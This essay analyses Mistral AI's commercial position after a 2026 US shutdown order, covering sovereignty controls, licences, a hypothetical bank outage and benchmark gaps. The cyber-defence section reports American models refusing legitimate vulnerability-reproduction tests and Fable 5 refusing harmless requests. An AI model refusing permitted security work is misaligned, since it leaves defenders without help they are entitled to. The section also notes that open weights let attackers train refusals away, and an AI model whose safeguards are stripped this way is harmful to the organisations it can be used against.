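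The number of customers doesn't show whether the order helped either. Nolan writes that Mistral passed 100 large enterprise customers "over the past year", but most of that year came before June. The September figure is higher, but "more than 100" in August could already have meant 120, and nobody has explained whether the two counts use the same definition.

The way Mistral sells makes a quick effect unlikely. Marjorie Janiewicz, the chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers have multiyear deals, and Mensch spoke of private companies committing for five or seven years. Under such contracts, Mistral's engineers work inside the customer's systems. A manufacturer alarmed in June might still have been comparing suppliers in December, and revenue in the second half of 2026 would mainly reflect contracts from 2025 and early 2026. The lack of a visible jump so far is therefore weak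 evidence against the claim that the order helped.

The contracts reported since June do not show whether the order brought Mistral customers. By 17 June Mistral had a five-year deal to bring AI into France's nuclear operations, but no company negotiates such a deal in less than a week, so talks must have begun before the order. In September, Numspot, a French cloud company, extended its partnership with Mistral to sell public bodies and regulated industries a complete service based on Mistral's models. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the two companies' existing work for the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. Such customers had reasons to want a French supplier long before Fable 5 existed.

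When Mistral AI announced its €3 billion funding round in September, it wrote that demand for control and independence "is growing internationally", but it gave no revenue figure and did not mention the order. It may have been tactful because it has American investors and customers. But it was raising money on the promise of sovereign AI, so it had good reason to publish a striking number if it had one.

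Settling the question would take a monthly record of new contracts from before and after 12 June, or a survey in which buyers gave their reasons for choosing Mistral. Neither appears to be public as of early December 2026, and no revenue figure published since July isolates an effect of the order. Even a clear rise in sales would not by itself show that the order was responsible, because other things were pushing customers towards Mistral at the same time. Nolan mentions a company that ran up a $500 million bill for Anthropic's Claude, a story that made executives wary of giving staff unlimited access to the most expensive models. Mistral sells smaller models that cost less to run. In May it had also bought Emmi AI, an Austrian startup that models physical systems for industrial engineering, which supports its deals with Airbus and BMW.

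When Nolan asked Mensch what the week after the shutdown had been like, Mensch called it "more hectic for our customers than for us" and did not describe a rush of buyers. Many of Mistral's customers evidently use American models too, and had problems to fix after the shutdown.

### Whether Mistral wants to be Europe's champion

Nolan questions whether Mensch wants the role, partly on the basis that 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from outside Europe. But Mensch said under oath in May that about 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe as a whole, which leaves 25% for the rest of the world.

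Both numbers could be correct if the sales mix changed sharply between May and August. For the outside share to rise from 25% to 40%, sales outside Europe would have had to double in 12 weeks if European sales stayed flat, and more than double if they grew. That would be an odd result of an order that supposedly sent Europeans to Mistral. More probably, the two figures measure different things, such as revenue already earned and the value of contracts signed, or one of them is imprecise. The sworn figure is slightly more credible, and if it is right, Europe accounts for more of Mistral's business than Fortune suggests.

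Foreign sales are in any case a poor sign of reluctance. Mensch told the deputies that Europe should stop thinking of sovereignty as isolation and ask what leverage it has. By this reasoning, Europe can put pressure on its foreign suppliers of digital services only if it exports some too, so a Mistral contract in Texas or Seoul strengthens its position. The argument suits a company that wants to sell everywhere, but it also makes sense. Its weakness is that Mistral's exports would have to become large enough for Americans to miss them, and Anthropic's revenue is many times Mistral's.

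Mensch was also more forthright in Paris than in Fortune. When Cyrielle Chatelain, who was writing the committee's report, asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, he replied that the company turns down such approaches and hopes eventually to list its shares. He said Europe needs to create independent champions, and "that is what we are working on". To Nolan he described himself as "a businessman" who gets drawn into politics because AI is about power. The difference is not surprising, since in Paris he was addressing legislators with public contracts to award, and Fortune is an American business magazine.

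Mensch seems to resist a role defined by the French state. Nolan writes that President Macron has often pulled him into politics, and by October FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) described a company that wanted influence in the industry and not only a place in Macron's speeches. Public buyers account for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones for about 10%. Mensch told the deputies that he was not trying to raise that share by much, shortly after urging them to direct public spending towards European AI. These aims are compatible if private sales grow as fast as public sales. But Mistral plans to earn about four-fifths of its software revenue from private customers, so it will build what they pay for, and few of them need a European substitute for Mythos.

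## What control a customer gets from Mistral's sovereign AI

Private customers pay Mistral partly for control over their AI, and how much they get depends on how they run its models. There are five separate things a customer might want to control:

- Location: where computers store and process the customer's data.
- Operation: who runs the service from day to day and can suspend an account.
- Weights: who has a copy of the model's parameters.
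- Machines: who owns the computers.
- Law: which governments can give orders to each company involved.

A company can have one of these without the others. If an insurer in Munich uses an American model that runs in Dublin, its data stay in Europe, but an American company operates the service, holds the weights and is subject to US law. Who holds the weights can also matter more than who made the model. In August 2026, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announced that the company's platform would also offer GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Mistral's copy runs on infrastructure that Mistral controls, so Z.ai cannot switch it off.

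### What Mensch and the Commission mean by sovereignty

Mensch told the National Assembly in May that Europe obviously could not compete without depending on non-European companies. He described leverage rather than independence. He cares about how much European companies own of the value chain, the steps from electricity to finished AI service. In the Assemblée nationale record, he puts electricity at about 10% of the total cost, so if Europe supplied only the power, about 90% of the value would go elsewhere.

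Mensch uses a narrower definition when he talks about customers. *Keep Your Hand on the Switch* (Blatter, 2026) reports that he told German radio in March that people need to control the "on and off switch" for critical systems themselves. Lacroix emphasizes choice. *'Getting control where we can'* (Gerut, 2026) reports his view that customers should decide where each part of their work runs, with private tasks on their own premises and heavier computing in their own country.

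Strengthening Europe's bargaining power and giving a customer control over its own access to AI are different goals, and a purchase can serve one without the other. A bank that uses a Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud adds to Mistral's revenue, and so to Europe's bargaining power as Mensch sees it, but an American company can still cut the bank off. If the bank runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, it controls its access but does nothing for European industry. Fortune's argument starts from a cut-off, so it depends on the customer having that control.

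The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) defines sovereignty for officials assessing bids for cloud contracts. It sets eight objectives: strategic, legal, data and AI, operational, supply chain, technological, security and environmental. Officials give each bidder a level from 0 to 4 on every objective. At level 0, companies from outside the EU have exclusive control under foreign law. At level 2, EU law applies and is enforceable, but material foreign dependencies remain. Level 4 means complete EU control with no critical dependency outside the Union. Officials reject any bidder that misses the minimum level on any objective.

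The Commission applied these rules to a €180 million contract for the EU's own institutions, which it awarded to four providers in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Each bidder also received an overall score based on 48 criteria. Officials take the share of available points a bidder earned on each of the eight objectives, multiply it by that objective's weight and add up the results. Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%, while legal sovereignty has 10%. A provider with zero for legal sovereignty and full marks everywhere else would therefore score 90%. The minimum levels are meant to exclude such a provider, and the Commission says it gave legal sovereignty a low weight because other parts of the tender contain legal safeguards.

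A bank worried about a repeat of June would learn little from a provider's overall score. The most relevant factor is the provider's ability to keep operating when someone demands that it suspend the service, but this is only one of six factors under strategic sovereignty, which counts for 15% of the score. The bank would have to ask how the provider did on that factor alone.

Mistral would probably do well on some objectives and badly on others. The Commission considers how far a provider relies on European financing, and Mistral has large American and Korean shareholders. Mensch told the deputies that foreign capital is acceptable as long as the right people keep control. Any service that runs on Nvidia chips seems unable to reach level 4 on supply chain, and Lacroix says Europe has no equivalent to those chips.

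According to The Executive Brief's *EU launches sovereignty package with auditable UAL cloud rules*, the levels are also non-binding, unlike SecNumCloud, a French security certification that is binding for government procurement. The article reports that the EU now wants a single auditable set of levels. Until one is in force, the meaning of "sovereign" in a sales brochure depends on the seller's contract.

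### How customers run Mistral's models

Customers of Mistral's hosted service pay by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Mistral can stop the service, as any host can. Requests go to a global address unless the customer picks a region, and Mistral's *Regional inference* documentation makes no commitment about where requests to the global address are processed.

Customers can pay 10% more for a regional endpoint, an internet address that sends requests only to data centres in one region. Mistral offers one for Europe and one for the United States. The European endpoint uses data centres in the EU and in EFTA countries, a trade group that includes Switzerland and Norway, so some processing may happen outside the EU.

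The regional promise covers the text a customer sends and the answer it gets back. Mistral may handle account settings, access keys, billing and usage records elsewhere. The August announcement also allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" outside the region to sub-processors, companies that Mistral hires to handle part of the work. A customer cannot judge whether this exception is harmless without knowing who those companies are and what they receive.

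The regional endpoints don't support some features, including batch jobs, file storage and Mistral's hosted agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The regional guarantee doesn't cover work that depends on these features. The guarantee is also difficult to check. Mistral advises customers to keep a log of the address they called, but the log proves only where they sent the request. They have to trust Mistral about the location of the machine that answered.

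It is also unclear who owns the machines behind the hosted service. Mistral's documentation describes them as "managed by Mistral", which could include rented machines. According to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European suppliers, the service runs mainly on Google Cloud, by default in Ireland. An older Mistral help page puts the servers in Sweden, and Mensch told the deputies that the company has a 25-megawatt cluster there. Mistral has been adding data centres quickly, so both locations may have been correct at different times. A customer buying protection from American orders needs a current answer in writing. According to the same directory, customers have ten days to object when Mistral adds a sub-processor.

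Mistral also sells through American clouds. TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0* lists Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms among those that offered Large 3, Mistral's flagship before Large 4, at launch. This is convenient for customers that already keep their software there, but the cloud company then operates the service instead of Mistral.

Customers can also download open weights without asking permission and install the models themselves, or pay to license Mistral's platform and have its engineers set everything up on infrastructure the customer pays for. Mistral wrote in August that most of its customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". A company's "cloud environment" may be an account with Amazon, so it is unclear from this statement how many customers own the machines.

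The most isolated option is a deployment with no internet connection. *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026) describes how Microsoft customers can run two Mistral models this way through Azure Local, Microsoft's system for running its cloud software on a customer's site. Medium 3.5 is an open-weight model, so a capable IT department could have run it offline without Microsoft. OCR 4, a document-reading model, is proprietary, and companies rarely let such models leave their own servers for fear that someone will copy them. Even when OCR 4 is on a customer's disconnected machine, the customer's right to use it depends on a contract.

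### What the licences allow

Mistral's reputation for openness can mislead buyers, because the terms differ from model to model. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* goes through the company's own list. With Large 4 and OCR 4 added, the main cases are these:

| Model | Licence | Can a bank download it and use it internally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large 3, Small 4, Ministral 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Large 4 | Mistral's own, based on the MIT licence | Yes |
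| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT licence | Yes, if it meets the added terms |
| Voxtral TTS (speech) | Creative Commons, non-commercial | It can download it, but not use it commercially |
| Codestral (code), Embed, Moderation, OCR 4 | Proprietary | Only under a contract with Mistral |

Apache 2.0 gives customers the most security. Under its terms, the rights it grants are perpetual and irrevocable, so existing users could keep using Small 4 even if Mistral stopped publishing it. By contrast, Mistral does not publish the weights of Codestral, its coding model, even though code is what many companies would least like to send to an outsider.

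Large 4 is Mistral's strongest open-weight model. Its licence lets companies use, change, retrain and pass on the model, but any company in the business of selling access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for commercial use, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, sets a similar condition only for groups with more than $20 million in revenue. Mistral's condition has no revenue threshold, so it also covers small European hosting companies.

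The exception protects Mistral's income and matters mainly to customers without their own data centre. Any hosting company can offer Small 4, so a customer that loses one host can look for another. But only Mistral and the companies it has approved can offer Large 4, and if Mistral had to stop offering it, those companies' licences might be in doubt too.

Open weights also don't reveal what data a model was trained on. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, Mistral has given no information about the data it used for pretraining, the main stage of training. A customer that downloads Large 3 can inspect and adjust its behaviour but still doesn't know what went into it. This was one of the founders' complaints about closed models in 2023.

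### American law and data in European data centres

European buyers mention the US CLOUD Act of 2018 more often than any other foreign law. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid warrant or similar demand, even if the data are stored in a European data centre. EU data protection law restricts such transfers, so a provider may be unable to comply with both laws. The Commission's framework includes exposure to such foreign laws among its criteria, and Heise's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* describes this as a direct response to the CLOUD Act.

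Using a French supplier reduces this exposure but may not remove it. If Mistral rents machines from Google, an American company is still involved. American courts can also claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States, and Mistral both sells there and runs an American endpoint.

Encryption protects stored files better than it protects AI requests. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. But a model normally needs readable text, so whoever operates the machine can usually read it during processing. Some newer hardware limits this access. A simpler protection is for the supplier to delete everything after answering, which Mistral offers as "zero data retention". This is separate from the choice of region, and a customer may need both.

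The CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to data, whereas the June order took a service away, so what a customer should buy depends on which of these it fears. A company that fears only disclosure could keep using an American model for work that contains nothing secret, but one that fears a cut-off needs a replacement for any essential work, even work that isn't sensitive.

Companies that use AI to check their software have both worries, because the supplier sees the source code and a list of unfixed security flaws. Mensch told the deputies that letting Mythos scan the French army's code was out of the question. He was promoting a rival product, but the concern is reasonable, and it also applies to customers outside France who use Mistral's hosted service.

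### A bank loses its supplier at 5:21 pm

Suppose a bank in Milan uses an AI model to check its software for security flaws. At 11 pm each night, a program starts sending the day's new code to the model, and developers read the results before the code goes live in the morning. One evening at 5:21 pm in Washington, which is 11:21 pm in Milan, the US government orders an American supplier to stop serving foreigners and gives it 90 minutes to comply, as it did in June.

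| How the bank runs the model | What stops, and when | What the bank can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American model on the supplier's servers | The check, by 12:51 am | Use another model or delay the new code |
| Mistral's hosted service | Nothing, unless Mistral depends on the American company that gets the order | Carry on, and prepare a copy of the weights |
| Mistral model on an American cloud | The check, by 12:51 am, if the order covers that cloud service | Switch to Mistral's own servers |
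| Open weights on the bank's machines | Nothing | Carry on |

With the American hosted model, the check stops partway through, and the bank keeps only the findings it has already received. It might be able to use an older model from the same company, as Anthropic's customers could in June. It could also switch to another American supplier, though Washington could send that company a letter the next day. Conventional scanners, which search code for known patterns of error, would still work. The damage would be small for a night or two, since the bank can hold back risky changes. It would grow over several months, because the developers would have to adapt their tools to a different model and learn what it misses.

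If the bank uses Mistral's hosted service, the outcome depends on who owns the servers. An order to Anthropic or OpenAI has no effect on a French model in a data centre that Mistral owns. But if Mistral serves the bank from rented Google servers and the order goes to Google, the check could stop until Mistral moved the work elsewhere. The bank would have no say in how quickly Mistral did this or which customers it moved first.

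A bank in Milan that buys from Mistral still depends on a supplier subject to a foreign government. Mensch told the deputies that export controls apply to Mistral because AI counts as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. EU rules let most dual-use goods move freely between member states, so a French export order could more easily restrict a customer in London or Zurich than one in Milan. France also has a strong commercial reason not to issue such an order, because it would ruin Mistral's main selling point. That offers some reassurance, but the US government issued its June order even though it hurt a leading American exporter.

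Moving from American hosting to Mistral's therefore replaces the US government's power to interrupt the service with the French government's. This is a clear improvement for a French bank, which can go to French courts and lobby French ministers. An Italian bank also gains some protection from EU law. A Brazilian or Korean bank gains less, and its main reason to choose Mistral would be that the French government seems less likely than the US government to use that power.

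If Paris did order Mistral to stop, the hosted service could disappear as quickly as Fable 5 did. The bank could then rent GPUs from a European cloud company and run Large 4 itself, since the licence allows internal use. The move might take hours if the bank had rehearsed it, but more likely weeks if it still had to find the hardware and get approval from its security department. The bank should also have downloaded the weights beforehand, because Mistral distributes them through Hugging Face, a website run by an American company, and the download page might be unavailable in a crisis.

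When the bank runs Mistral on Microsoft's cloud, its access depends on Microsoft. The model would keep running under an order that named only Anthropic's models, but an order to Microsoft to stop serving foreigners would shut it off, and Mistral couldn't prevent that. The model's French origin does help the bank recover, because Mistral also offers its models on its own servers. If the bank already has an account there, it may be able to redirect its requests the same night, although any adjustments it has made inside Microsoft's system may not carry over. An American proprietary model might not be available from a comparable host outside the United States.

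A disconnected Azure Local system would keep running through the night because Microsoft has no connection to shut it down. For the following months, the bank would need to know its contract terms, including whether the software needs periodic renewal and who repairs it if Microsoft must withdraw support. An open-weight model makes this less worrying because the bank can reinstall the same model on other software.

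If the bank runs open weights on its own machines, the order has no effect that night. The bank doesn't depend on another company to answer its requests, and nobody can recall a file it has already copied. Mensch's talk of a switch suggests this protection, but among Mistral's options only self-hosting fully provides it. The program that sends code to the model and collects the results must also run locally, or the bank will have a working model that it cannot use.

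Self-hosting is expensive. According to Cornelißen, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, and the compressed version needs four GB300s. The bank would also want spare equipment and staff who can make repairs at night, because a broken machine stops the check just as a government order would, and machines fail much more often than governments issue such orders. For a small bank, a hosted service with guaranteed uptime could well be more reliable in an ordinary year. Small 4 would be cheaper to run, though a smaller model will probably miss more flaws.

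The more serious objection is that downloaded weights do not improve. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Mensch's campaign for European models, argues that open models are a weak safety net because outsiders decide on their versions, abilities and licences. A downloaded copy can also become outdated quickly. Mistral reports that about three weeks of further training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, from 28% to 41%. A bank that kept its original copy would miss later gains like this, while attackers could use newer models.

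Mistral has found that Large 4 could help people attack other organisations' systems, and it plans to tighten the model's safeguards over the coming months. Customers who run the weights themselves will keep the older safeguards until they install a new version.

But a frozen model stays useful for a while, and the bank can train its copy further on its own code or replace it with an open-weight model from another country instead of relying on Mistral's next release. Even an ageing model can keep running the nightly check while the bank chooses a replacement carefully. The protection the model provides in the meantime depends on how good it was when the bank downloaded it.

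## How far Mistral's models are behind the leaders, and why

The best open-weight model Mistral offered at the end of October 2026 was far stronger than the best one it offered in August. Nolan wrote her profile before that improvement, and she had good reason to say Mistral was behind. Mistral released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in June 2025. OpenAI had released its first in September 2024, and Mistral's still trailed one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3, its flagship for the next ten months. On some tests it came close to the level OpenAI's models had reached "a year and a half ago".

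Eighteen months before August 2026 is early 2025, about ten months before Large 3 came out. Mistral was therefore about ten months behind on those tests when it released the model, and the other eight months passed while it kept the same flagship. Nolan doesn't name the tests, and a different selection would give a different lag.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026. Its nickname, Le Chonk, is a nod to fans who had wanted a giant Mistral model, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The company planned about three weeks of tests with developers, security specialists and governments, and continued training the model during that time. It published the improved weights on 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc,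 2026).

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, describes this "mixture of experts" design. The model has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects four for each token, plus one more that it always uses. It needs enough memory for all its parameters, but only about as much calculation as a model one-twentieth of the size. It reads text and images and can take in a million tokens at once. According to Mistral, Large 3 had the same kind of design, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

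Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen says the training took roughly two months, which comes to about 5.5 million GPU-hours.

In October Mistral wrote that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) reports the company's claim that it is the strongest open-weight AI outside China. Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026) reports the claim that it is the best open model built in the West. All three claims exclude Chinese models, which are the strongest open-weight models. Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) reports that Large 4 came behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in the first independent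 ranking.

### The gap in points

That ranking came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. It has nine tests, and office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with secret questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so that developers cannot train their models on them.

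| Model | Developer | Can people download it? | Score on version 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Not by 27 October | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 |
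| Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |
| Medium 3.5 | Mistral | Yes | 5 |
| Small 4 | Mistral | Yes | 4 |

Mistral's scores come from Artificial Analysis' late-November page *Mistral*, which uses a slightly revised version of the index. The other scores are from October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the October ranking and held first and second place by mid-November. Large 4 was therefore at least 32 points behind the leader.

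Testers disagree about which American model is best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 professional tasks but finds it weak at software engineering. It calls Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated. The order hardly matters for Mistral, because even Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest-scoring of the three American flagships in October, had nearly twice Large 4's score.

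The index doesn't fully support the word "significantly" in Mistral's claim about Western models. According to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), Le Fil IA's summary of a report by the French site ActuIA, the preview scored 25, the same as Muse Spark Open from the American company Meta. The final version scored one point higher. Large 4 does much better than Meta's model on some coding work, though, scoring 41% against 6% on one test.

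A gap in points also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Early in October, the preview scored 38 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's tests. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, the preview's score dropped to 25 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so the gap grew from 20 points to 33 although neither model had changed. Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost a similar number of points.

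One possible reason is that these models had learned from public test questions, by accident or on purpose, and did worse when the questions were secret. But Artificial Analysis also added a scientific research test that counts for 15% of the total, and most open-weight models score below 10% on it. A bank has little use for a model that can do physics research, so the older, smaller gap may be more realistic for such a customer.

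### The gap in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret. It is the time between a model's release and that of the first rival to score as high on the same version of the same index.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale for comparing models over time. According to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*, the flagship that Mistral released on 18 November 2024 scores 129. A model that the Chinese company Alibaba released on 19 September 2024 has the same score, so Mistral was at least 60 days behind. Ten models ranked higher, so Mistral was not at the frontier even then, but its flagship matched a model that OpenAI released two days later.

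Calculating Large 4's exact lag would require the release date of the first American model to reach 26 points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, but the Chinese models allow a rough minimum estimate. When version 4 of the index appeared in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month earlier, led it with 51 points. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that by 30 April two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, had 54 points, a week after their release. Chinese developers therefore took a little over four months to pass GPT-5.2.

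Large 4 scored below the best Chinese open-weight models when it came out, so it must be further behind the leading American models than the Chinese ones are. If the Chinese lag was still about four months in October, Mistral's was longer. The wider gap on version 5 suggests that the Chinese lag had grown too, at least on the hardest tasks. But Mistral has clearly gained ground since the summer. Medium 3.5, released in April, scores 5 on the same scale, compared with 26 for Large 4.

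### Coding

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead is tiny on the tests Mistral cites. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 tasks that measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Large 4 scored 19.7% on it and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3%, a difference of about half a task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands, Large 4 scored 41% and GLM-5.3 scored 40%.

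A change in the test conditions can easily reverse leads this small. When Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode with its own software for letting models read files and execute commands, a recent version of the DeepSeek model scored 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Mistral also left Kimi K3.1 Pro out of its comparison, which was fair while Moonshot had not published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than any American model.

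Mistral did better on efficiency. On a broader coding index, Large 4 tied with GLM-5.3 but used 47% fewer tokens per task. That lowers the bill for hosted customers, and a bank running the model on its own machines could get more work out of them.

Mistral also considered programmers' preferences. In a comparison run with the data company Surge AI, graders who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of the prompts and to DeepSeek's model on 56%. They preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%. All three results come from the same exercise, so Mistral's gap to Opus 5.5 should be taken as seriously as its lead over the Chinese models.

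The extra training in October raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score by 13 percentage points, and Mistral saw "no signs of saturation". Mistral used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. But the overall index rose by only one point, from 25 to 26. Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of that index, so its gain alone would add about 1.3 points, which means that on average the model had hardly improved at anything else.

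### Cyber defence

Nolan argued that Europe needs frontier AI for cyber defence, and Large 4 does better in that area than its overall score suggests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Cyber Index, which combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix software flaws. Large 4 scored 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and the recent DeepSeek model (57%) but ahead of Kimi K3 (41%). Mistral said the preview was among the top five models in the world, open or closed.

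The preview's most impressive result was on one of the three tests, where a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. The preview scored 82%, more than any other model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so, as Maier points out, the result partly measures refusal policy. The refusals also lower the American models' scores on the whole index. If the three tests count equally, a model that refuses one of them can't score above 67%, and the preview must have averaged only about 34% on the other two.

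If Opus refuses to help a hospital's security team prove that a flaw is real, Large 4 is the better tool for that job, even if Opus is the more capable model. The team may not care whether a model is unable to help or refuses to. This is a strong argument for Mistral, and it became stronger in July, when Fable 5 returned and was more likely to refuse harmless requests.

But the argument compares Mistral with the wrong American product. The defenders in Nolan's account wanted Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, so Opus's refusals don't show how Mythos would perform. An agency that has Mythos has less reason to switch. The many European companies that cannot get it must in practice choose between models that often refuse and open-weight ones. DeepSeek's open-weight model scores higher than Mistral's Large 4, but a buyer who rules out Chinese models has a good reason to pick Large 4.

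The results also make it harder to believe Mensch's claim in May that Mistral's models could find everything Mythos had found. Mistral's newest general model then, five months before Large 4, was Medium 3.5. A score of 5 on a general index doesn't rule out skill at one kind of work, but it makes it very unlikely that Mistral could match Anthropic's best model for security.

Publishing the weights gives attackers the same ability. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in three sets of test prompts, the highest share it measured among open models. Maier replies that anyone with the weights can train these refusals away, which the figure does not measure. Mistral offers a version with reduced moderation only to vetted partners, so other honest customers may face refusals that a determined attacker has already removed.

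### Why Mistral is behind

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nolan that companies like Mistral are capable of catching up but will struggle to stay level. One reason he gives is that the leading laboratories have accumulated many small improvements, which he calls tricks, that can double or triple training speed on the same hardware. With methods twice as fast, a rival could have trained Large 4 in one month instead of two, or used the second month to improve it.

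The laboratories find these tricks by experiment. A researcher trains a model with a new idea and checks whether it is better, which it often isn't. Each attempt uses GPUs, and a company that has committed most of its GPUs to its next flagship model has few left for ideas that may fail. A company with many more can train the flagship and run experiments at the same time, then use whatever worked in its following model while its competitor is still copying the previous one. In Russell's view, this ability to test new ideas quickly and repeatedly is the real advantage at the frontier, and it takes a lot of computing power.

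Mistral has far less money to buy that power:

| | Mistral in Fortune, August 2026 | Mistral after its September round | Anthropic in Fortune, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total raised, including debt | roughly $4 billion | about $7.5 billion | |
| Valuation | roughly $23 billion | about $24 billion | $965 billion |
| Revenue | over $1 billion expected by the end of 2026 | | $47 billion a year at the current rate |

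The updated total adds the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September to its earlier equity and debt. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Large 4, also gives the €3 billion figure. At its August rate, Anthropic would bring in that much revenue in less than four weeks. Much of that revenue goes on serving customers, and Anthropic has other costs to pay, but the difference is still enormous. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, has a similar advantage over Mistral.

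Nolan writes that this "funding chasm may partly explain" Mistral's slump in 2025. "Partly" is right, because several Chinese developers publish better models than Mistral even though US export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips. If computing power alone determined model quality, they would probably do worse than Mistral, which can buy those chips freely.

Lacroix gave Nolan another reason. He said everyone dreams of building the best models, but that Mistral takes a "breadth-first" approach while the Chinese companies typically go for depth. Mistral builds models for speech, scanned documents and industrial engineering, which takes researchers away from its flagship model. A third of its 168 open jobs were in selling to and supporting businesses, according to the recruitment tracker Zeki Data.

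This means some of the gap comes from Mistral's own choices, and Large 4 suggests that Mistral can narrow it by choosing differently. The Chinese companies also make catching up easier, since they publish their weights and often describe their methods, so Mistral doesn't have to discover everything itself. But published work is available to everyone, so it can't put Mistral ahead of the leaders. Russell's argument is therefore more convincing about closing the last of the gap than about the progress Mistral made in 2026.

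### Which work needs a stronger model

Mistral replies that most business tasks don't need the strongest model, and that test scores understate the value of what it offers. It wants customers to run routine work on small, specialised models and use a larger one only when a task needs more reasoning. Mistral's smallest current models, the Ministral 3 family, can run on a single GPU, so companies can predict their AI bills.

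Kan and colleagues, who don't sell models, agree with part of this. They write that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. They left government work out of their benchmark to concentrate on fields where the strongest models matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Mistral's chatbot for French civil servants does the kind of work they left out.

A small difference in accuracy between models matters much more on long tasks. Suppose a weaker model gets each step of a job right 98% of the time, and a stronger one 99.5%. For a one-step job, such as reading the total on an invoice, hardly anyone would pay much more for the stronger model. But if the job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the weaker model succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power) and the stronger one about 78%. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true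 gap may be smaller, but it still widens as tasks get longer.

Mistral's reply therefore holds for short tasks that a company does in large numbers and can check easily, such as transcribing calls, extracting figures from forms, sorting complaints or summarising a memo, but not for rewriting a large program or searching one for unknown flaws. If a model misses a flaw in a bank's software, the bank sees the same result as if there were no flaw, and an attacker with a better model might find it.

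Small 4 costs an average of 4 cents per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 96 cents for GPT-6.1 Terra, the cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models in October. Small 4 fails nearly all of these tasks, which are meant to be hard, but the price difference shows how much a company could save on work it can do.

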